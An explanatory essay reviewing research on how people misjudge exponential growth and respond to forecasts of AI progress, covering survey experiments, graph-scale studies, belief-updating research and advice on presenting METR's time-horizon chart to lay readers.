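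People accept some unpleasant conclusions about AI. Meikle cites a Gallup survey in which about three-quarters of Americans were optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, while nearly as many expected it to destroy more jobs than it created. Most didn't expect to lose their own jobs. He attributes this to motivated reasoning, and he is probably right about some respondents. But if AI eliminated a fifth of all jobs, four-fifths of workers would be right to say their jobs were safe. The survey also counts against the simplest version of Meikle's theory, since people who reject bad news in general would have denied the job losses too.

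A second explanation for low ratings is that people disbelieve large numbers. In Meikle's bank-account experiment, the typical person thought that $1 growing at 50% a year would become about $135 after 40 years. Someone with that intuition who thinks humans are 1,000 times ahead of computers would expect humans to still be about seven times ahead 40 years later, but steady 50% growth would put computers 11,000 times ahead. A person who then sees "600,000 times" after 50 years may suspect a trick or a mistake in the program, as they would with a similarly large figure about savings.

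Disbelief of this kind could lower agreement in both groups, but it doesn't easily explain why people agreed less about humans than about chimpanzees. For the same growth rate, anyone who thinks chimpanzees are less intelligent than humans should have seen larger numbers in the chimpanzee version. In the human group, people who saw the most extreme results because they chose the fastest growth agreed as much as the others.

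Participants may also have doubted that the question made sense, since, as Meikle acknowledges, they might not place human and computer intelligence on the same dimension. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further in HeraldNet's *Chimps can do something that AI can't*, saying that the notion of intelligence as a substance that comes in different amounts is a "folk idea" with no basis in cognitive science. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any human but can't find a banana, which a chimpanzee does easily, so it is hard to say what "1,000 times more intelligent" would mean for any of the three.

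People asked such a question may rely on whatever AI did last. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports laboratory experiments in which people judged an AI by what is difficult for humans. They took failure at a task that is easy for people as strong evidence that the AI was bad in general, and success at a hard one as strong evidence that it was good. Both inferences are unreliable because different tasks are difficult for machines. Someone who has just watched a program fail at a child's puzzle might put humans a million times ahead, but put computers ahead after watching one play chess. A few minutes later, they would have little reason to defend a conclusion drawn from either answer. The natural rating for a statement that seems meaningless is 4, and most of Meikle's averages are close to that.

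### When it is rational to reject the result

A person can also reject the result because it suggests that one of their estimates was wrong. If a valid calculation leads to a clearly false conclusion, at least one of its assumptions must be false. An engineer whose calculations imply that a bridge will weigh less than its own railings looks for the mistake.

Revising an estimate because of what it implies can be good reasoning even when the implication is improbable rather than impossible. Suppose someone thinks computers are equally likely to improve by 25% or 50% a year. If humans start 1,000 times ahead, computers will be 70 times ahead after 50 years at the first rate and 638,000 times ahead at the second. The person also has some separate knowledge of how far technologies tend to get in half a century, and on that basis thinks an outcome like the first is nine times as likely as one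 like the second. After combining the two kinds of evidence, they should lower their probability for the faster rate from 50% to 10%.

Most people know far more about the world in general than about how fast computer intelligence grows each year. If they spend a few seconds choosing 50% from a list of five rates, for 10 cents, they should be more willing to give up that rate than a firm belief that contradicts it.

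Participants could also keep their estimate of the rate but drop the assumption that it will last. If exponential progress in AI depends on new breakthroughs, as Ge and colleagues argue, nobody can guarantee it for 50 years. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about whether advanced AI will transform society come mostly from different philosophies of how technology has changed and will change, and much less from disagreement about the machines themselves. If so, participants who accept or reject the assumption of steady growth are taking sides in that dispute.

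However, results that look absurd sometimes come true. Meikle reports that a dollar bought one transistor in 1968 and 10 million in 2002, growth of about 61% a year for 34 years. Someone who guessed 60% in 1968 could have calculated that a dollar would buy almost 9 million transistors by 2002. If they had then lowered their guess because the result seemed ridiculous, they would have made an excellent forecast worse.

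In 1990, according to Meikle, the scientists who planned to read the human genome gave themselves 15 years to do it, although they had read only one ten-thousandth of it in the year before. At that speed, the job would have taken 10,000 years. They counted on faster computers, and finished in 13 years. With steady growth, their output would have had to increase by about 92% a year.

Rejecting a result can be reasonable, depending on what else the person knows and what they do next. Someone who lowers the growth rate, or says that growth will slow after ten years, makes their beliefs consistent again. Someone who insists on the starting point, the rate and 50 years of steady growth, but still denies the conclusion, has made a mistake. It would also be suspicious if a person looked for faulty assumptions only when they disliked the answer, like an engineer who checks the sums for a bridge only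 when the result would delay construction.

### Letting people choose what to revise

An experiment could separate these explanations by asking people what they want to change. It would need a quantity with a clear unit, such as the length of task that an AI can complete or the price of a solar panel, because people may interpret "more intelligent" differently. Participants would enter their own figures, rather than choose from a menu, for the starting value, the yearly growth rate and the number of years they expect that rate to last. They would also give a range for each figure to show how sure they were. Then they would forecast the final value directly, before seeing any calculation.

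Suppose a participant says that AI can complete tasks that take people two hours, that this length will double every year, and that the doubling will continue for ten years. Those answers imply tasks of 2,048 hours, about a year of full-time work, but the participant directly forecast 40 hours, or one working week. The researcher shows the participant both figures. The participant can then change the starting value, the rate, the number of years or the forecast, or leave them all as they are and explain why.

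This participant could make the forecast and the assumptions agree by cutting the growth rate from 100% to 35% or by raising the forecast of 40 hours fiftyfold. They might well do some of each. If they cut the rate to 60%, the assumptions would imply about 220 hours, and they could raise the forecast to match. On a logarithmic scale, changing the rate would close 57% of the gap and changing the forecast would close 43%, so the updating weight of the forecast would be 0.43.

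The researcher would also vary how pleasant and how large the result is. To vary pleasantness, half the participants could read that longer tasks will mean cheaper medical research, and the other half that they will mean fewer jobs in their own line of work. Ideally, the researcher would ask participants how much they like the outcome rather than assume it. To vary size, some participants would calculate three years ahead and others 20. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of revisions.

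| Reason for rejecting the result | Expected pattern of revisions |
|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People cut their assumptions more when the result is unpleasant, above all when it threatens their own work or identity |
| Disbelief at large numbers | People resist more as the number grows, whether or not they like the result, and also resist a correct bank balance |
| Doubt that intelligence has a single scale | Resistance to "times more intelligent" mostly disappears when the question is about hours or dollars |
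| Working back to a bad assumption | People change the assumption they were least sure of, and their new answers are consistent |

Real participants would probably revise their estimates for mixed reasons. Someone might correctly identify a doubtful assumption, but have looked for one only because they disliked the result. The researcher could detect this by comparing how often people revise after pleasant and unpleasant results that are equally far from their direct forecasts.

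A bank account with a guaranteed rate would make a useful extra test because people could revise only their forecast. Anyone who still rejects the calculated balance has misunderstood the growth or doesn't trust the calculation. It would also help to have one control group that answers twice without seeing a calculation and another that sees a calculation from a stranger's answers. If the second group revised their forecasts as much as people shown calculations from their own answers, it would matter little whose beliefs the number came from.

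Researchers could use short-term forecasts to check whether revised answers are more accurate. They could ask participants what the time horizon or a product's price will be in six months, then score the first and second answers against the outcome. People who become more consistent don't always become more accurate. For example, the participant who settled on 220 hours would have moved further from the truth if the original answer of 40 hours had been right.

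No experiment on technological progress seems to have shown people what their own estimates imply. The closest is a survey by Menon and Zhang, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The researchers told 2,440 American adults about the rapid development of AI and how soon it might reach human level. Participants then expected automation somewhat earlier, but their views on policy hardly changed. Because the information came from the researchers, the survey measured how far people believe an outside forecast, which they could doubt without contradicting anything they had said.

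## Experiments that change the format or supply outside information

People who misjudge growth may do better when it is described differently. The Swiss students who guessed 15,000 infections when the right answer was a million were one of four groups in an experiment by Schonger and Sele (2020), *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*. The experiment randomly assigned 459 students to four versions of the same imaginary epidemic. Two groups read the daily percentage growth in infections, and two read how many days infections took to double. Within each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other estimated how long the country would take to reach a million cases.

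| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given the percentage | Median answer, given the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth (26% a day, or doubling every 3 days) | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth (9% a day, or doubling every 8 days) | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
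| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 | 80 |

On questions about cases, giving students doubling times reduced the share who guessed too low from 90% to 67% for fast growth and from 65% to 41% for slow growth.

Doubling times probably help because people can count doublings in their heads, while hardly anyone can multiply by 1.26 thirty times. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in thirty days, and 974 cases become almost a million. The median answer of 256,000 is exactly what 1,000 becomes after eight doublings, so the typical student may have rounded the starting number and lost count near the end. These numbers also made counting easy. It would be harder with a doubling time of 131 days and a forecast for three years ahead.

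The questions about time appear to eliminate the bias partly because they measure errors in days instead of cases. A student who is wrong by a factor of four about the number of cases is wrong by only two doublings, or six days in the fast epidemic. Schonger and Sele also judged each format by how many people underestimated growth, so a student who thought it would take two days to reach a million cases would count as unbiased.

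Students did even worse when they had to judge a change in the growth rate. Slowing the epidemic from 26% to 9% a day would prevent about 985,000 cases within the month. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who saw percentages and 82,000 among those who saw doubling times. Among students who answered this question first, most gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. This resembles the mismatches that an implication test is designed to detect. When the question was how much time the country would gain, the two groups' median answers were 60 and 50 days, respectively, and the correct answer was 50. Voters have to make the same kind of calculation when they judge a proposal to slow down a technology.

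### One trend in two formats

The number of transistors on a chip has risen by about 41% a year, which is the same as doubling every two years. Asked how many times more transistors a chip will have after 20 years, a reader who knows only the percentage may add 41% twenty times and answer nine, while one who knows the doubling time can count ten doublings and reach 1,024. A reader who loses count and stops at eight doublings will answer 256, which is still far closer than nine. If asked how long the number of transistors will take to grow a thousandfold, a reader who makes the same mistake will answer 16 years instead of 20.

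Schonger and Sele (2021) recommend the rule of 72, which estimates doubling time by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. It works well for savings but badly for very fast growth. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of about 590% a year. The rule converts 590% to a doubling time of 45 days, which would make AI seem to improve almost three times as fast as it did. Anyone who writes about AI should therefore calculate the exact doubling time and give it to readers.

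A falling cost can be described by its halving time. The cost of solar energy fell by about 11% a year from 1980 to 2020, so it halved roughly every six years. Someone who knew this could count six or seven halvings in 40 years and work out that the cost fell to about 1% of its 1980 level, the answer that only 21% of Gapminder's British respondents chose. Schonger and Sele tested only rising numbers, though, so it is a guess that halving times would help as much.

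### Correcting beliefs about the coronavirus

In March 2020, the psychologists Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast tested whether a short correction could change people's estimates of coronavirus growth and their support for social distancing. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes three experiments with Americans on Mechanical Turk. In the first, participants underestimated the growth in cases over five days by an average of 46%, and conservatives did so more than liberals.

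In the second experiment, a random half of the participants read three sentences before they estimated the past week's cases. The sentences said that many people wrongly imagine cases rising at a steady pace, and that American cases were doubling every three days. Compared with the other half, these participants gave estimates that curved upwards more, as the real figures had, and they supported social distancing more. But the text contained both a lesson about growth and a fact about the virus, so either could have caused the change.

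In the third experiment, everyone read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Half of them first had to estimate the number for every third day in between. That group's final forecasts were 173% higher than the others', or 2.7 times as high. The group also expressed more support for social distancing and a lockdown.

The evidence for an effect on policy support is weaker. Lammers and colleagues report that chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs about 2% of the time in each experiment, but they don't report the size of the difference, so it could be too small to matter in a vote. Participants were also reading about a danger that had closed their schools and shops that month, which may have made them unusually willing to learn.

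Higher forecasts weren't necessarily more accurate, either. Growth soon slowed, so correctly extending the doubling from the roughly 100,000 cases of 28 March would have produced a forecast about three times the confirmed total for 8 April.

### Ordinary and logarithmic graphs

Newspapers printed many of the pandemic's graphs on a logarithmic scale, where the distance from 10 to 100 equals the distance from 100 to 1,000. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues tested such graphs in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) on 95 students in Vilnius, about half of whom studied foreign languages and half computer science. Each student saw invented daily case numbers for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. The table shows how many answered correctly.

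| Task | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say when one country's cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which of two countries a third would resemble | 60% | 96% |

The most common mistake was reading a logarithmic graph as if it were an ordinary one. A point halfway between 100 and 1,000 stands for about 300, but many students said 500. The computer scientists were no better than the linguists at any of this, though they were more confident.

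Students also predicted how many new cases one country would have on day 10. The researchers' answer was 640. Students who saw the ordinary scale predicted about 350 on average, which is too low by a factor of 1.8. The difference that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report between the groups implies an average of about 1,100 on the logarithmic scale, which is too high by a factor of 1.7. On this question, the logarithmic scale replaced an underestimate with an overestimate that was proportionally almost as large.

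Results from other studies conflict on which scale is better, and Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think this is because the studies used different tasks. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested predictions and favoured the logarithmic scale, while studies in which people described a graph favoured the linear one. Findings on political effects also conflict. *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* reports that the scale changed what people wanted governments to do, but *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on support for confinement.

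After the first round, the Vilnius students read two slides about their graph and answered the same questions again. Computer scientists' accuracy in reading a value from the logarithmic graph rose from 35% to 89%, but the linguists' rose only from 50% to 58%. On the ordinary graph, the computer scientists' average prediction for day 10 rose from 414 to 615 and the linguists' from 282 to 406. The lesson may not explain all of the improvement, because the second set of graphs had extra labels and gridlines, and no group answered twice without a lesson. The students who gained most already knew some mathematics, so two slides may help the general public less.

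### Telling people when AI will arrive

A better format helps people who already have the right facts. To test the effect of new facts, researchers usually ask everyone for an estimate, give the facts to a randomly chosen half, and then ask everyone again. Ideally, they follow up weeks later to see whether any change has lasted.

Few experiments have given the public expert forecasts of AI. Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), a survey of 2,440 Americans, comes closest to a direct test. Participants either read nothing or read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those who read a forecast worried more about technological unemployment than those who didn't. But people who read an early date were generally no more worried than those who read a later one, and no more in favour of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for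 retraining. According to a UC Merced press release, the early dates did make people slightly more anxious, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected the job losses to happen.

The 34-year difference between the forecasts had surprisingly little effect. If people had moved even a tenth of the way from their own date to the one they read, the 2026 group's estimates would have been more than three years earlier than the 2060 group's. Perhaps people didn't believe the forecasts. Or they may have had no date in mind to revise, only a feeling that machines threaten jobs, which any article on the subject would strengthen.

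In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such revisions more precisely, though for the share of jobs replaced rather than for dates. They asked about 4,100 full-time workers in the United States and Japan what share of jobs generative AI would replace. The median answers were 10% within a year, 20% within five years and 30% within ten. The workers then read that "a well-known study" put the share at either 14% or 47%, and answered again.

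Most of them hardly moved. For the ten-year forecast, 59% of the Japanese and 46% of the Americans repeated their first answer. The average updating weight, the share of the gap that people closed, was 0.11 in Japan and 0.07 in the United States. The two groups had read figures 33 points apart, but their ten-year forecasts ended up only about 3.6 points apart in Japan and 2.3 in the United States. For the one-year forecast, the weights were 0.03 and 0.02. (The paper's text describes these as revisions of whole percentage points for each point of gap, but its table shows hundredths.)

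Small revisions were a sensible response to this information. The workers didn't learn who had done the study or when the jobs would go, so the information had little bearing on next year. The studies behind the two figures had also estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, not how many it would replace. Some people revised as a careful reasoner would. Americans who were unsure of their first answer closed 15% of the gap for the ten-year forecast, while confident Americans closed about 5%. But around a fifth of Americans moved their one-year forecast away from the figure they had read, which looks more like carelessness than thought.

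The information may have affected what people planned to do. In Japan, 75% of those who read the higher figure wanted to use generative AI at work, compared with 70% of those who read the lower one. In the United States, the share was 63% in both groups.

### Worry, policy and demonstrations

People respond more when the news is about their own job. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 American workers how likely they were to lose their job to automation within ten years, and the average answer was 35%. Some of them then saw their answer next to the average from an earlier survey of people in their occupation. Those who saw an average 50 to 100 percentage points above their own answer wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher, and roughly doubled the universal basic income they favoured. They were also more inclined to join a union,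 but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

That is a modest response to such bad news. A worker who had put the risk at 20% and then read that it was 70% or more would, on average, have raised their preferred tax rate from, say, 20% to 24%. Workers responded about the same whether the researchers attributed the figure to expert economists at Oxford or to people in similar jobs. If anything, they responded slightly more when it came from people in similar jobs.

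In three earlier experiments by Zhang, making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies that would prepare workers for it (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2019). Golin and Rauh note that Zhang's participants did revise their beliefs about automation, so they had taken in the information.

Political arguments have somewhat larger effects than forecasts. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), and showed some of them an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. Among people shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0 and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. About 43% of all respondents said they would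 sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did so when they reached the website. Most of these experiments measure policy support by asking about it, so they may overstate what people will do.

Only 24% of the same respondents picked the correct description of how chatbots work from three options, fewer than would be expected from random guessing. Most also overestimated the number of industrial robots in their country, so accurate figures would make the technology seem less advanced than they had thought.

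A demonstration might be more convincing than a number. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors that showed workers a video of a language model doing the task they performed most often at work. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. According to its registered plan, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment that ran in June 2026, also used videos and measured both policy views and expectations about jobs and income. Measuring both should help to show whether people change their policy views because their expectations of AI have changed.

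Experts' beliefs are also hard to change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, but most of the public hasn't, so the public's small revisions must have a different cause.

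None of this evidence shows much about how long the changes last. It is hard to find experiments on AI forecasts that surveyed participants again weeks later, or experiments that showed the public a record of AI's past progress and asked for a new prediction.

### Whether people resist bad news

One explanation for small revisions is that people accept good news more readily than bad. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan made the best-known case for this in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). Participants estimated their own risk of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease, then saw the average risk for people like them and made a second estimate. They revised more when the average was below their first estimate than when it was above it. If the same is true of technology, a translator who dreads AI will respond less to a forecast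 of rapid progress than to one of slow progress.

Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the method can produce this pattern even in people with no bias, partly because of how it sorts good news from bad. A woman might believe that the average risk of some disease is 40% and that hers is half that, 20%, because she exercises. If she learns that the average is really 30%, that is good news, and she should lower her own estimate to 15%. But the researcher classifies it as bad news because 30% is higher than her 20%, and records that she moved the wrong way.

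The reverse happens to people who think their risk is above average. A smoker who believes the average is 20% and their own risk is 40% should raise their estimate of their own risk on learning that the average is 30%. But because 30% is below 40%, the researcher would count this as good news that the smoker rejected. If both kinds of person were equally common, the errors might cancel. However, most people put themselves below average for most misfortunes, so the method will record more resistance to bad news than to good. These people may be right, since a few people at high risk can pull the average above most people's risk.

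Sharot and Neil Garrett replied in 2017 that the asymmetry survived their corrections for such problems. But in 2022, Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Ulrike Hahn found the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism can't be the reason. This makes it risky to assume that people resist bad news about AI, especially since researchers would have to ask each person whether a forecast was good or bad news to them. They would also need to ask what people thought experts expected. For example, someone might expect a milestone in 2050 and think experts expect it in 2070. If they then learn that experts actually expect it in 2060, they have learned that it may come sooner, even though 2060 is later than their own date.

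Most of the effects in Golin and Rauh's experiment came from workers who received bad news, but these were effects on policy preferences, not on the workers' estimates of their own risk, so they don't conflict with the results above. Workers who learn that their job is in danger have a new reason to want a basic income, while those who learn that their job is safe may still want one for other people.

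### What a chart of AI progress tells a lay reader

METR staff worry about how the public reads their chart of time horizons. The writer Derek Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works there, as saying that "people are reading too much into the graph". A time horizon of 12 hours means that a model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person 12 hours. A reader who sees "12 hours" next to the model's name may well think instead that it works for 12 hours, or that it can replace an employee for a day and a half.

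A 50% chance of success is too low for most jobs, so Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, also shows a version of the chart for 80% success. A figure for near-certain success is almost impossible to measure, though readers would probably prefer one. According to METR (2026), measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR also points out that its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together. A caption that says "half the time, on self-contained tasks" would be easy to add and would prevent some of these misunderstandings.

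The chart's scale affects how readers interpret it. If the chart is printed 12 centimetres high, with Claude Opus 4.6 and its 12 hours at the top, an ordinary scale puts GPT-5's three hours at three centimetres and GPT-4's four minutes at less than a millimetre, so AI seems to have made no progress for years and then improved suddenly. A logarithmic scale that starts at GPT-3.5's 30 seconds puts GPT-4 at 3.4 centimetres and GPT-5 at 9.7, which looks like a steady climb. But if other readers resemble the Vilnius students, many would take a point halfway between the lines for one hour and ten hours to mean about five hours, when it means a little over three. Writing each model's horizon next to its point would help on either scale.

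Schonger and Sele's results suggest describing the trend by its doubling time and by how long it would take to reach some level. "Grows by 590% a year" is accurate but nearly useless. "Doubles every 131 days" is better, and "becomes ten times as long in about 14 months" is better still because it leaves the reader nothing to calculate. The last version also makes the uncertainty easy to express. A tenfold increase takes about ten months at METR's doubling time for the period since 2024 (89 days), and nearly two years at its doubling time for 2019 to 2025 (seven months).

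Test scores need different treatment because they can't exceed 100%. A rise from 94% to 97% on FrontierMath would look trivial, even though the model would fail half as many problems. A writer could report failures instead of successes when scores are high. Low scores are clearer as counts, such as four problems solved in a hundred where the previous model solved two. Lay readers also need to know what the problems are, or they may think "94%" means 94% of all mathematics.

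All of these formats make it easier to continue a trend, which helps only if the trend continues. In the coronavirus experiments, people who had help made higher forecasts just before growth slowed. In 2021, Schonger and Sele suggested teaching students several shapes of growth, including straight lines and S-curves, and how to choose between them. They also warned against the belief that exponential growth is always fast, because people who hold it may not recognise such growth early on. However, the simple S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data had a ceiling far below what models achieved within months, so a reader who had learned always to expect growth to level off would also have forecast badly.

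A writer can separate the arithmetic from the forecast. If task length keeps doubling every 131 days, it will grow tenfold in 14 months. Whether it keeps doubling depends on money, computer chips and new ideas, and the writer should give the main reasons for doubt next to the number. People who reject the forecast would then at least know which part of it they are rejecting.

Any such explanation also needs a harder test than most experiments so far have used. When every correct answer is high, an explanation that merely makes people guess higher will seem to work. A fairer test would show people early data for several real but unnamed technologies, including transistors, which kept improving for decades, and carbon capture, which barely grew. Someone who had learned only to guess higher would do well on transistors but overestimate carbon capture.
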